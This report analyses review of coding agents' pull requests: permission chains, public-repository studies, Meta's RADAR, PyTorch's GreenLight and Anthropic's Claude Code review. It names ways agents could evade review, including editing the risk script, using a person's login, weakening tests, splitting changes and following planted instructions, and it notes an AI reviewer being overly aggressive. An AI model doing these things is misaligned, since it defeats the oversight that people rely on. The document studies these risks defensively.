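The gate does not protect the payment code if that code ends up on the list of files the agent can change without a person's approval. In the first version of the web shop's design, the list starts with the help pages and the risk script. The script determines whether payment code needs approval, so an agent that can change the script can exempt the payment code, which therefore joins the list in the next round. Once the script and its workflow require human approval, the list contains only the help pages and other low-risk files, and later rounds add nothing to it.

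### Where the chain ends

A human code owner protects the risk script only while GitHub requires approval from code owners, and that requirement is a setting stored outside the repository's files. Accounts with permission to edit the setting can change it without a pull request, so neither the risk script nor the code-owner file can protect it, and the only protection is to limit which accounts have that permission.

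That list depends on other permissions. Anyone who can make an account an administrator can give it control of the gate, and so can anyone who has that person's login. The chain of permissions has to end with credentials that only people can use. If Ana administers the repository from a machine that also runs her agents, and they can reach her login, every protection that depends on that login also depends on the agents choosing not to use it. She could keep a separate administrator account and sign in to it only from a device that no agent can reach.

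Even then, one person could change the rules alone. The two-person requirement in SLSA's *Source* is meant to prevent unilateral changes to the software, but it covers only protected branches, not GitHub's settings. A team that wants the same guarantee for its review rules needs a second person to approve settings changes too.

gittuf, a tool that keeps a signed log of changes to branches, can enforce such an agreement. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026), its root policy lists the trusted key holders and sets how many of them must agree to change the root policy itself. Verification runs outside the code host and uses keys that the host does not have, so control of the host alone is not enough to produce a valid record. People still have to choose the first key holders and keep the keys away from their agents. They also have to decide how many must agree. If the web shop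 required both Ana and Ben, neither could weaken the rules alone, but they could not repair a broken rule while one of them was away.

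## Public repositories: who reviews agents' pull requests and what gets through

Review settings determine when someone has to approve a change, but not how carefully they read it. Anyone can read the pull requests, comments and merges in public GitHub repositories, so researchers can study how often people review agents' work and how much they catch. Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of about 932,000 pull requests that identifies those by coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Most of the pull requests that researchers have examined closely date from 2025, when the agents were weaker than they are now.

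### How often a person takes part

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and 22.7% had reviews only from AI reviewers. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

These figures probably understate human review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they missed approvals given without a comment. The sample also includes pull requests that nobody merged, where a missing review did no harm.

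For a fairer comparison, they looked at repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people.

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

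In the shared repositories, people took part in reviews about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the change. The low overall rate of human participation for agents' changes therefore seems to depend more on which repositories agents work in than on reviewers ignoring them. But people reviewed agents' changes without an AI reviewer only about a third as often as they did people's changes.

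In the shared repositories, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling Copilot to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on other people's pull requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the whole change or only the error message. They have also helped shape the next revision, so they are less independent when approving it. Duma and colleagues put most of the remaining comments in a single category for human review, which includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

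Review may have become less thorough since then. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, and people were writing fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower for what the paper calls automated fleet accounts. Comments per line is a rough measure, since longer code does not always need more discussion.

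### Who merged and who decided

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, classified 29,585 completed agent pull requests by who initiated and who approved them. They treated the account that made the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged the pull request as the approver, even if it had not submitted an approving review.

Automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. A person had reviewed 33 of these changes before the bot merged them. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set up automatic merging for changes that pass their tests. GitHub's logs show who executed a merge but not who decided on it, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided on alone.

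That limit depends on being able to tell people and agents apart by their accounts. Chung and Hassan counted an account as human unless GitHub listed it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". By that method, all the merges agents made through Manji's account at Bashi AI would have counted as human.

The same problem affects their figures on who starts the work. They found that people started at least 95.6% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools, which account for 70% of the sample. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) points out that Codex commits under the developer's login, so many of the people who appear to have started this work may only have asked Codex to do it.

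Review practices also varied widely between tools. About 76.5% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools were resolved without entering a review phase, whereas 90.3% of Copilot's entered one. A request for review counted as entering this phase, even if nobody responded. The data also don't distinguish a thorough review from a 30-second "looks good to me".

Chung and Hassan could not tell which of these merges broke a rule, because GitHub shows branch-protection settings only to accounts with administrative access. The record can look the same whether a repository never required approval or its administrator bypassed the requirement.

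### How often someone else approves

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measures separate approval more directly, though only for changes meant to make software faster. It compares 247 such changes by agents with 128 by people, in repositories that had pull requests from both.

| | Agents' fixes | People's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
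| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |

Agents' fixes were approved less often than people's, but they also rarely merged without approval. The percentages imply that about 81% of the agents' merged fixes had a separate approval, compared with about 64% of the people's. When a person's fix merged without approval, its author had usually merged it. In these repositories, separate approval limited agents more than people.

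How much mandatory review limits an agent seems to depend partly on whose name is on the pull request. In crewAI, an open-source project, an agent's pull request to delete two lines stalled waiting for approval. Four weeks later a developer opened a pull request to delete the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening it. The same thing happened with the project's two other performance fixes by agents. An agent using a developer's login might have been approved just as quickly.

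The number of rejected pull requests is a poor guide to how many bad changes reviewers stop. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 717 agent pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Reviewers had visibly contributed to 15.4% of the merged ones, by giving feedback that led to changes or by adding commits.

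### Fixes after the merge

If review lets faulty code through, someone may have to fix it later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for such fixes after 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones, all in repositories with at least 500 stars. They searched for later pull requests that merged within 30 days, were classified as fixes, and edited at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by whether the later change repaired a problem the earlier one had introduced, and a language model judged the rest. One of the two researchers then checked a further sample and found that the model had correctly identified 90% of the changes it labelled as repairs.

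To compare agents with people, they used only merges from the same period that had a full 30 days of follow-up.

| | Merges | Later fixed | Not fixed | Odds of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 | 1,938 | 74 ÷ 1,938 = 0.038 |
| People | 4,063 | 95 | 3,968 | 95 ÷ 3,968 = 0.024 |

The odds ratio here is about 1.59. Odds are the number of cases in which something happened divided by the number in which it did not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Because some projects fix bugs more promptly than others, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues then compared agents and people only within the same repositories and got 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The true ratio could therefore be only slightly above 1 or more than 2.

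About 3.7% of the agents' merges needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of the merges by people. The absolute difference is small, at roughly 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges.

Of the 263 verified fixes to agents' merged changes, 69.6% were opened by the same agent product that made the original change, such as Codex, though not necessarily in the same session. People opened 27.4%. These figures aren't evidence that agents usually discover their own mistakes, because a person may have noticed the fault and told the agent to fix it. Each fix by an agent is also another change that needs review.

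Later fixes are an indirect measure of review because a fault is counted only if someone notices it, traces it to the right code and repairs it within 30 days. A project with many attentive users may record more fixes than a neglected one with worse code. The count also leaves out faults that reviewers caught before the merge, and it may include some that they couldn't have spotted by reading the change.

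Across all repositories in the study, agents' merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review time and fewer review comments and other review events. Within the same repository, however, a merge with ten times as many of these events had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also break more often, so the extra review is unlikely to have caused the faults. To measure what review prevents, researchers would need to compare similar changes that did and did not receive it.

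### Twice the pull requests and no more reverts

Results from a private, mid-sized software firm are more encouraging. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

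The firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. AI reviewers did much of the extra work.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

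By the end, about a third of pull requests had no human review, and most of the rest had only an approval without comment. Duma and colleagues' method would have counted those approvals as no review.

Despite this, reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. He and colleagues also checked for follow-up fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that these developers were simply busier.

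This is consistent with the higher odds of a fix in public repositories. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied earlier agents and linked each fix to the files it repaired, while He and colleagues had no data on individual files. The developers at the firm may also have checked the AI's work carefully before opening a pull request.

The stable revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a change that took the product offline would probably have led to a revert. But the number of reverts can rise even as their share of pull requests falls. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. If 20 of every 1,000 pull requests had been reverts at first, there would now be 28 among 1,800. The firm would be undoing 40% more changes, although the share of reverts would have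 fallen from 2% to about 1.6%.

Harmful changes that nobody notices don't affect the revert rate. Suppose a company ships 40 harmful changes in a year, notices half of them and reverts those. The next year it ships 80 but notices and reverts only a quarter, perhaps because fewer people read the code. It makes 20 reverts in both years, but 20 harmful changes remain in its software after the first year and 80 after the second. The same problem limits what Meta's and Anthropic's revert figures can show about their code.

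GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes such faults. An agent's code may pass every test but lack a permission check in a part the tests don't cover. At the web shop, a new order page might show each customer the right order but also let anyone who changes the number in the address see someone else's. Ordinary customers would notice nothing wrong, so the shop might never revert the change. GitHub also warns reviewers about agents that weaken or remove tests, and about new functions that duplicate existing ones. It cites *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study that found agents' code contained more redundancy, yet reviewers felt better about approving it.

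GitHub advises reviewers to follow the most important path through the code from input to output, and to require a new test that fails on the old version. An engineer at Bashi AI likewise found review most useful when it tested a change against something outside the code.

### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should stop requiring people to review most changes. He argues that agents can already serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing style and explaining the code to the rest of the team. He calls combining AI authors with mandatory human reviewers "a dead end". Agents write long, plausible code whose errors are hard to see in a list of changed lines, so people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as agents write more, which leaves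 less time for each change.

He would have an independent agent review most changes. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, code for which a named person is legally accountable, and anything the reviewing agent flags as uncertain.

The study of one company by He and colleagues supports his point about capacity. His claim that people merely rubber-stamp agents' code has weaker support, because he cites a 2015 paper about review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. Silent approvals are consistent with the claim but do not prove it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test for AI labs, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. A software team could test its reviewers the same way.

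The strongest reply to Monperrus is that people and agents catch different bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and developers had found the other half only afterwards. The study credited the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, with finding a bug if one of its top five comments identified it.

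| | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs found only after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found | 398 | 321 |
| The agent missed | 102 | 179 |

This agent found 719 bugs, including 321 that human reviewers had missed, but it missed 102 that they had caught. Using both would have caught 821. The agent's higher total does not show that it is better than people, because the researchers chose the bugs so that people had caught exactly half. The results strongly support adding an AI reviewer, but only weakly support replacing human reviewers with one.

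Even the total of 821 holds only if people would review just as well after reading the agent's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor problems. The developers found more of those but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, so finding them required more knowledge of the project. In the open-source tasks, AI reviewers had about half the odds of finding a bug when the pull request was a bug fix. This matters because agents open most of the fixes to their own work. Some AI reviewers also trusted misleading descriptions or code comments, which the author of a change controls.

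Developers also adopted more of the code suggestions from human reviewers (56.5%) than from AI reviewers (16.6%), according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). This is weaker evidence against Monperrus, because developers may have ignored good suggestions.

The gap in bug-finding may close quickly. Between February and July 2026, the share of bugs that the best Claude model found rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. But the benchmark consists of bugs that someone eventually noticed, and it was not designed to include changes written to deceive a reviewer. Monperrus accepts that related models may share blind spots, and that there is no complete defence against instructions hidden in the code under review. He suggests requiring several different models to agree.

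His plan to involve people when an agent is uncertain would not protect against a harmful change that the agent confidently approves. A fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve every change to refunds, would still apply.

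## Meta: merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

Meta runs a system much like the one Monperrus recommends, in which people review mainly the riskier changes. Its earlier rule was that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). A diff is Meta's name for a pull request. The newer system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), approves and merges changes that it rates as low-risk and passes the rest to human reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and early results.

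### More code than people could review

Over one year, lines of code per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to coding agents.

Reviewers did not keep up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell (Adams and colleagues don't give the figures), and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta decided to save its reviewers' time for changes that need human judgment.

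### One change from submission to merge

Many of the agent-written changes come from RACER, Meta's tool for routine code maintenance. Each type of task has a runbook, a reusable prompt with instructions and constraints. RACER merges about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without revisions by a person.

Suppose a runbook tells the agent to remove code that nothing uses any more, and the agent deletes an old function. It makes the change in an isolated environment, runs some checks and submits the result. RADAR then applies these steps, and a failure at any of them sends the change to a human reviewer:

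1. RADAR classifies the source. Here an agent wrote the change, and it came from a RACER runbook.
2. It checks the runbook's last 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service), and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues do not state.
3. It checks the runbook's daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
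4. It checks whether the change touches code that always needs a person.
5. It compares the change's risk score with a threshold.
6. A language model reviews the code.
7. The change goes through "deterministic validation", which presumably means builds and tests. Adams and colleagues barely describe this step.

An approved change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, before RADAR merges it.

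The risk score in step 5 comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Thresholds are percentiles, so P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk. Runbooks on an allowlist, which have strong safety records, get a threshold of P50, and other runbooks get P20. If the model places the deletion of the function at the 35th percentile, the change passes only if its runbook is on the allowlist.

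In step 6, the AI reviewer sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding log messages, and looks for risk signals. These include bugs, security vulnerabilities, slower performance and large structural changes. It approves only if it finds no risk signal and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues do not report how often reviews with a given rating are correct, so a rating of 8 cannot be read as an 80% chance of being right.

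Other sources follow different rules:

| Source of the change | Risk threshold | 60-day record | Daily limit | AI review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes a fixed edit | None | No | No | No |
| Program that uses a language model to write the edit | P20 | No | No | Yes |
| RACER runbook on the allowlist | P50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other RACER runbook | P20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human author | P5 | No | No | Yes |

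Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed the threshold for automated sources so far that the risk score hardly matters, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

Changes by human authors can get two levels of approval. A change that passes the first can merge at once, and a person reviews it afterwards. A change that also meets stricter criteria needs no human review. The author must have an eligible job, or more than 10 changes in the past year, and must belong to a team that is on call for failures.

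Human and automated authors are less distinct than they appear in the table, because people may use AI to write changes that RADAR counts as human, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. An agent working through a developer's login would probably go through the human route, as it would on GitHub. That route has a much stricter risk threshold, but no daily limit or 60-day record requirement applies to the agent.

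### Code that always needs a person

RADAR does not approve changes to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or code that already requires extra reviews. For human authors, Meta also blocks certain phrases and file types. A denylist permanently excludes runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas.

These exclusions still work when the risk score and the AI reviewer both misjudge a change, as would a fixed rule requiring a person to approve every change to refunds.

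Meta's protection for tests is weaker. To keep agents from changing test infrastructure without human oversight, it excludes runbooks whose names contain words such as "test". But a runbook with another name may also edit tests, and the AI reviewer treats test updates as a safe pattern. An agent could weaken a test that its own change had broken, and the reviewer might treat that edit as evidence that the change is safe. A rule based on which files a change modifies would cover this case.

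### What happened after the rollout

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. It was then approving 60.31% of eligible changes. Changes that RADAR had reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

Meta reached that approval rate after relaxing a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making them less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their revert and incident figures cover all the reviewed changes together, so the figures might not show an increase in incidents after the threshold changed.

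The two safety figures also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not merge. Those changes may have merged after human review or not at all. If none of them merged, and the comparison group includes only merged changes, the revert rate for RADAR's merges would be about 54% of the usual rate instead of 33%, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first instead of one fiftieth. If many merged after human review, the figures partly reflect human reviewers' work.

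Even after these adjustments, RADAR's changes would have far fewer incidents. The more serious problem is that RADAR selected these changes because they were unlikely to cause incidents.

### Safe changes or a good reviewer?

A risk score can produce a large difference in incident rates even if every change gets the same review. Adams and colleagues illustrate their score with a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Applied to 100,000 changes of which 100 cause incidents, it would divide them like this:

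| | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 4.4 |

Unflagged changes have less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of flagged ones, with no difference in how the two groups were reviewed. Most of RADAR's thresholds are much stricter than the one used for this flagging, and RADAR also excludes sensitive code and sources with poor records.

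Changes selected for low risk can have a low incident rate even if the automated reviewer is worse than a person. Suppose 10,000 low-risk changes cause one incident when people review them and two when RADAR does, while 10,000 of the remaining changes cause 100 under human review. RADAR's incident rate would then be one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, as Meta reports, even though replacing human reviewers had doubled the incidents among the changes it handled.

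RADAR can also look safer in the comparison without any change to its reviews. As it takes over more of the easy changes, a larger share of those left to people is difficult, so the incident rate in the comparison group rises. Adams and colleagues recognise most of these limits. They call their safety comparison observational and warn that unmeasured differences between the groups may affect the results.

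One piece of their evidence avoids the problem because it concerns only the changes that RADAR handled. Domain experts examined all the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", according to a footnote. This probably means the experts thought a human reviewer would have missed the faults too. But Adams and colleagues don't report how many incidents there were or how the experts decided.

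A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. Meta could send a random half of the changes RADAR approves to a human reviewer before merging, then compare the two halves. Both would contain the same mix of changes, so any lasting difference in reverts or incidents would come from the human review. The company has experience with such trials. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues at Meta (2025) list "Randomized Controlled Safety Trials" among the index terms of their paper on AI-generated patches in code review.

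The same selection affects results at other companies. The web-hosting company Vercel uses a classifier to pick candidates for automatic approval. According to Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the classifier rates 92% of security changes as high-risk, but only 0.2% of styling changes, so a low incident rate among the changes it rates low-risk would be unsurprising. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes automatic approval, which covers 19.2% of the company's pull requests, as "not just faster; safer". To show that it is safer, Intercom would have to compare it with human review of similar changes.

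If the changes RADAR approves rarely cause incidents, Meta could still reasonably approve them automatically and use its reviewers' time elsewhere, even if reviewers would have caught slightly more problems. The results are evidence that Meta can identify changes that seldom cause trouble, but not that its AI reviewer is better than a person.

### A reduction of "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, and they don't give the two medians or a formula for the percentage.

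They may have calculated the time saved as a percentage of RADAR's time instead of the original time. If so, human-reviewed changes take about 4.3 times as long as RADAR's, and RADAR cuts the time by about 77%. If they meant that human-reviewed changes take 3.3 times as long, RADAR cuts the time by about 70%. Either way, a change that took 10 hours with human review would take 2 to 3 hours with RADAR.

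They also report a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, which suggests that faster review accounts for only part of the gain. If the total time fell from 10 hours to 3, review took at most 3 hours with RADAR. It would have taken at most about 4.6 hours before the reduction, so faster review would explain at most 1.6 of the 7 hours saved. This calculation is approximate because medians don't add up exactly. Some of the remaining difference may exist because RADAR handles simpler changes, which also need less work from their authors.

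These figures come from comparing how outcomes change over time in two groups. This comparison is valid only if the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, and Adams and colleagues do not publish the full model. The figures support the claim that RADAR's changes merge sooner, but not a precise estimate of how much time RADAR saves.

### From approving changes to approving policies

Under ordinary mandatory review, someone approves a specific revision of a change. With RADAR, people decide in advance which sources may merge code, which thresholds apply and which code is off limits. Any change that meets those conditions can merge. The policy's owners replace the approver, and they may never see the changes their policy allows.

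RADAR still limits what agents can ship. RACER cannot merge a change to excluded code on its own, whatever its instructions. But an agent can now ship any change the policy allows, and no separate party has to approve it, unless an AI reviewer counts as one.

How much this weakens the boundary depends on what people approved in advance. A program that makes fixed edits determines every later change. If it only renames a function wherever it occurs, a person who has checked the program has a good idea of what all 5,000 resulting edits will look like. But a runbook's prompt can lead a language model to write many different changes, so when Meta lets a runbook merge its work, it is predicting that future changes will be as safe as past ones.

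A clean record doesn't rule out a significant incident rate. If 1% of a runbook's changes caused incidents, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 changes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At 2,000 changes a day, that rate would mean 20 incidents daily. Meta's other checks should reduce this risk, and its minimum number of changes may be well above 300, but a runbook with a higher daily limit needs a longer record.

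The record may also be out of date if someone has rewritten the runbook's prompt or Meta has replaced the model that carries it out. Adams and colleagues don't say whether either change resets the 60 days. A company that copies the design should reset them after either change, or at least lower the daily limit until the new version has its own record.

RADAR's thresholds, allowlist, denylist, runbook prompts and AI reviewer instructions are part of the review rules, so agents must not be able to change them. Adams and colleagues don't explain who can edit these settings or who must approve edits, so it is unclear whether RADAR passes the fourth test for a permission boundary.

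### Accidents and deliberate harm

The risk score predicts incidents, and most incidents are accidents that someone noticed. A deliberate attack may be designed to avoid causing an incident. For example, a planted instruction to leak customers' addresses might not cause one for months. If the model was trained mainly on past incidents, its training data contains few changes of this kind.

An attacker can also make a change look more like the safe ones, since small edits to files with a quiet history would probably get low risk scores. People without bad intentions may do this too, just to get a change merged. VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval*, a consultancy's second-hand account, reports that engineers at one company split up their pull requests to get past a risk classifier based on past incidents. An agent trying to finish its task could discover the same trick. Splitting is a particular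 problem for RADAR, which evaluates one change at a time, because each part of a harmful change may be harmless by itself.

A clean record doesn't help much against manipulation either. A runbook may run safely for 60 days and then read a file containing a planted instruction. An insider could also build a good record before misusing it.

The AI reviewer has a better chance of detecting an attack, because it reads the code itself. Its risk signals include exposed passwords and keys, ways around a login, and SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run their own database commands. It is also supposed to reject changes to business logic that need human judgment, which should include a change to something like the web shop's refund limit. In the organisation that largely bypasses the risk score for automated sources, the AI reviewer is the main check on what a change does.

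Adams and colleagues report no tests of RADAR against deliberate harm, such as planted malicious changes, misleading code comments or manipulated agents. They measure safety by reverts and incidents, and accept that these do not capture every kind of harm. The one-fiftieth incident rate therefore can't show how RADAR would respond to an attack, even if the comparison with human review were fair.

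Meta's security staff could measure how many harmful changes RADAR would merge by submitting some through an approved runbook in a test copy of the system. They should split some of these into several smaller changes. They should also give the same changes to ordinary human reviewers, who may miss many of them too.

### PyTorch's GreenLight

RADAR excludes open-source code, so it cannot approve changes to PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Meta created. In a May 2026 playbook for working with coding agents, the PyTorch project announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR (PyTorch, 2026). By November the project was using this version under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

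The plan in May limited these approvals to pull requests from maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. According to the playbook, RADAR depends on trusting the author, and the aim was to speed up changes that were already easy to review without lowering the standard for merging. An outside contributor's pull request would still need a person's approval, even if it made the same change.

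At PyTorch, people decide whom to trust, whereas at Meta an automated source can qualify through its record. For the part of the project that builds and tests the software, PyTorch (2026) requires a new maintainer to have merged at least six commits there, including one in the last six months. Someone then opens a pull request that adds the person to a file of merge rules, and the existing maintainers vote. The pull request must stay open for at least two business days and draw no objections from them.

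A maintainer who can approve a colleague's changes to certain files ordinarily needs someone else to approve their own. GreenLight can now give that approval, so an AI reviewer replaces the second person, as with Copilot's approvals. Under the playbook, people who submit agent-written code are still supposed to read every line of it, and in May the main PyTorch repository did not accept AI-generated code that nobody had reviewed.

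That safeguard depends on maintainers following the playbook. If an agent used a maintainer's login, as Bashi AI's agents used Manji's, it might get the maintainer's access to automatic approval. A change could then merge without anyone reading it.

Changes to the file of merge rules need human approval, as do changes to a code-owner file. Under the rule in the May plan, a maintainer who can approve changes to the merge rules could be eligible for an AI approval of a change to them. The playbook lists no exception for such files, although GreenLight's risk criteria may well exclude them. The vote and the two-day wait protect the merge rules only if an AI approval cannot replace those steps.

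The instructions for an AI reviewer can matter just as much. In October, Yang (2026), the PyTorch developer who wrote the playbook, complained in *AI Agents* that Claude was being "overly aggressive as a code reviewer". He wrote guidance for it on when a problem should block a change, including that problems already in the code should be fixed separately. This is sensible for a reviewer that only comments, but once a reviewer can approve changes, such guidance becomes part of the review rules.

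## Anthropic: human approval scaled to risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also stopped requiring a person to approve every change. In May 2026 it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its monorepo, the single repository where most of the company works. By September it was merging over 30,000 a day, as Anthropic (2026) reported in an October post about source control. The Claude Code team works in separate repositories, where a classifier determines how many people must approve each change, and some changes need no human approval.

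### What it would cost to read every change

Reading 30,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about 312 people reading for eight hours each.

| Period in 2026 | Changes merged a day | Hours of review | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2,500 | 208 | 26 |
| Early September | 17,000 | 1,417 | 177 |
| Around 9 September | 30,000 | 2,500 | 312 |

The early September figure comes from *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), which describes a company chart that peaks at 30,401 merges on 9 September. The headline number is therefore close to the chart's peak.

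Five minutes might be enough to review a change of 24 lines, the median at Google, but not one that touches several parts of a program. Few people could read code attentively for eight hours, and a second approver would double the total review time.

Money may be less of an obstacle than finding 312 reviewers, which would be hard at any salary. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), an AI review cost customers $15 to $25 on average in March. At that price, 30,000 AI reviews a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000. Having engineers spend five minutes on each review instead would take 2,500 hours a day and cost $300,000 at $120 an hour. The AI reviews are deeper than a five-minute read, though, and their price may have changed since March.

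Selective review is much more feasible, though it is difficult to choose the right changes to review. If people reviewed 5% of the 30,000 changes and spent 20 minutes on each, about 62 reviewers could do the work.

### The path of a change to Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the checks that a typical change goes through:

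1. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which looks for common coding errors. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context.
2. Required checks run on the pull request, including tests on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. The findings that survive are ranked by severity.
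4. A separate AI review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. The classifier requires approval from no person, one person or two. Some paths always need a person.
6. A merge queue runs the checks again with the change applied to the latest main.
7. The new code starts behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, and the release then widens in stages.
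8. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can turn off the flag, fix the code or revert the change.

Steps 3 and 4 give the AI reviewers a veto, whereas step 5 can remove the human approver, much as Meta's risk scoring does.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, reports that a person must always approve changes to certain paths, including billing, the auto-updater and the files that define automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. This rule keeps the team's records clearer than Bashi AI's, as long as agents cannot use people's logins.

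After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, the team also set a limit of three rounds, after which the reviewer asks the author to rethink the change. If a reviewer catches a harmful change 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, as in the earlier example, the change has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts and is almost certain to pass within 50. The limit helps only if an agent can't reset it by opening a new pull request.

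### At most one person, who may be the author

The team says it aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. This largely gives up the second test for a permission boundary, that a separate party approves the change.

How much protection Anthropic's approach gives up depends on whom the team wants to constrain. Suppose Ana at the web shop asks Claude to fix the delivery charge, reads the result and merges it. Someone other than the agent has then approved the agent's work. Under GitHub's requester rule, her approval of a Copilot pull request would not count, but under Anthropic's aim, she could be the only person involved. Her review is reasonable protection against the agent's mistakes, since she knows what she asked for, but not against her own mistakes or dishonesty.

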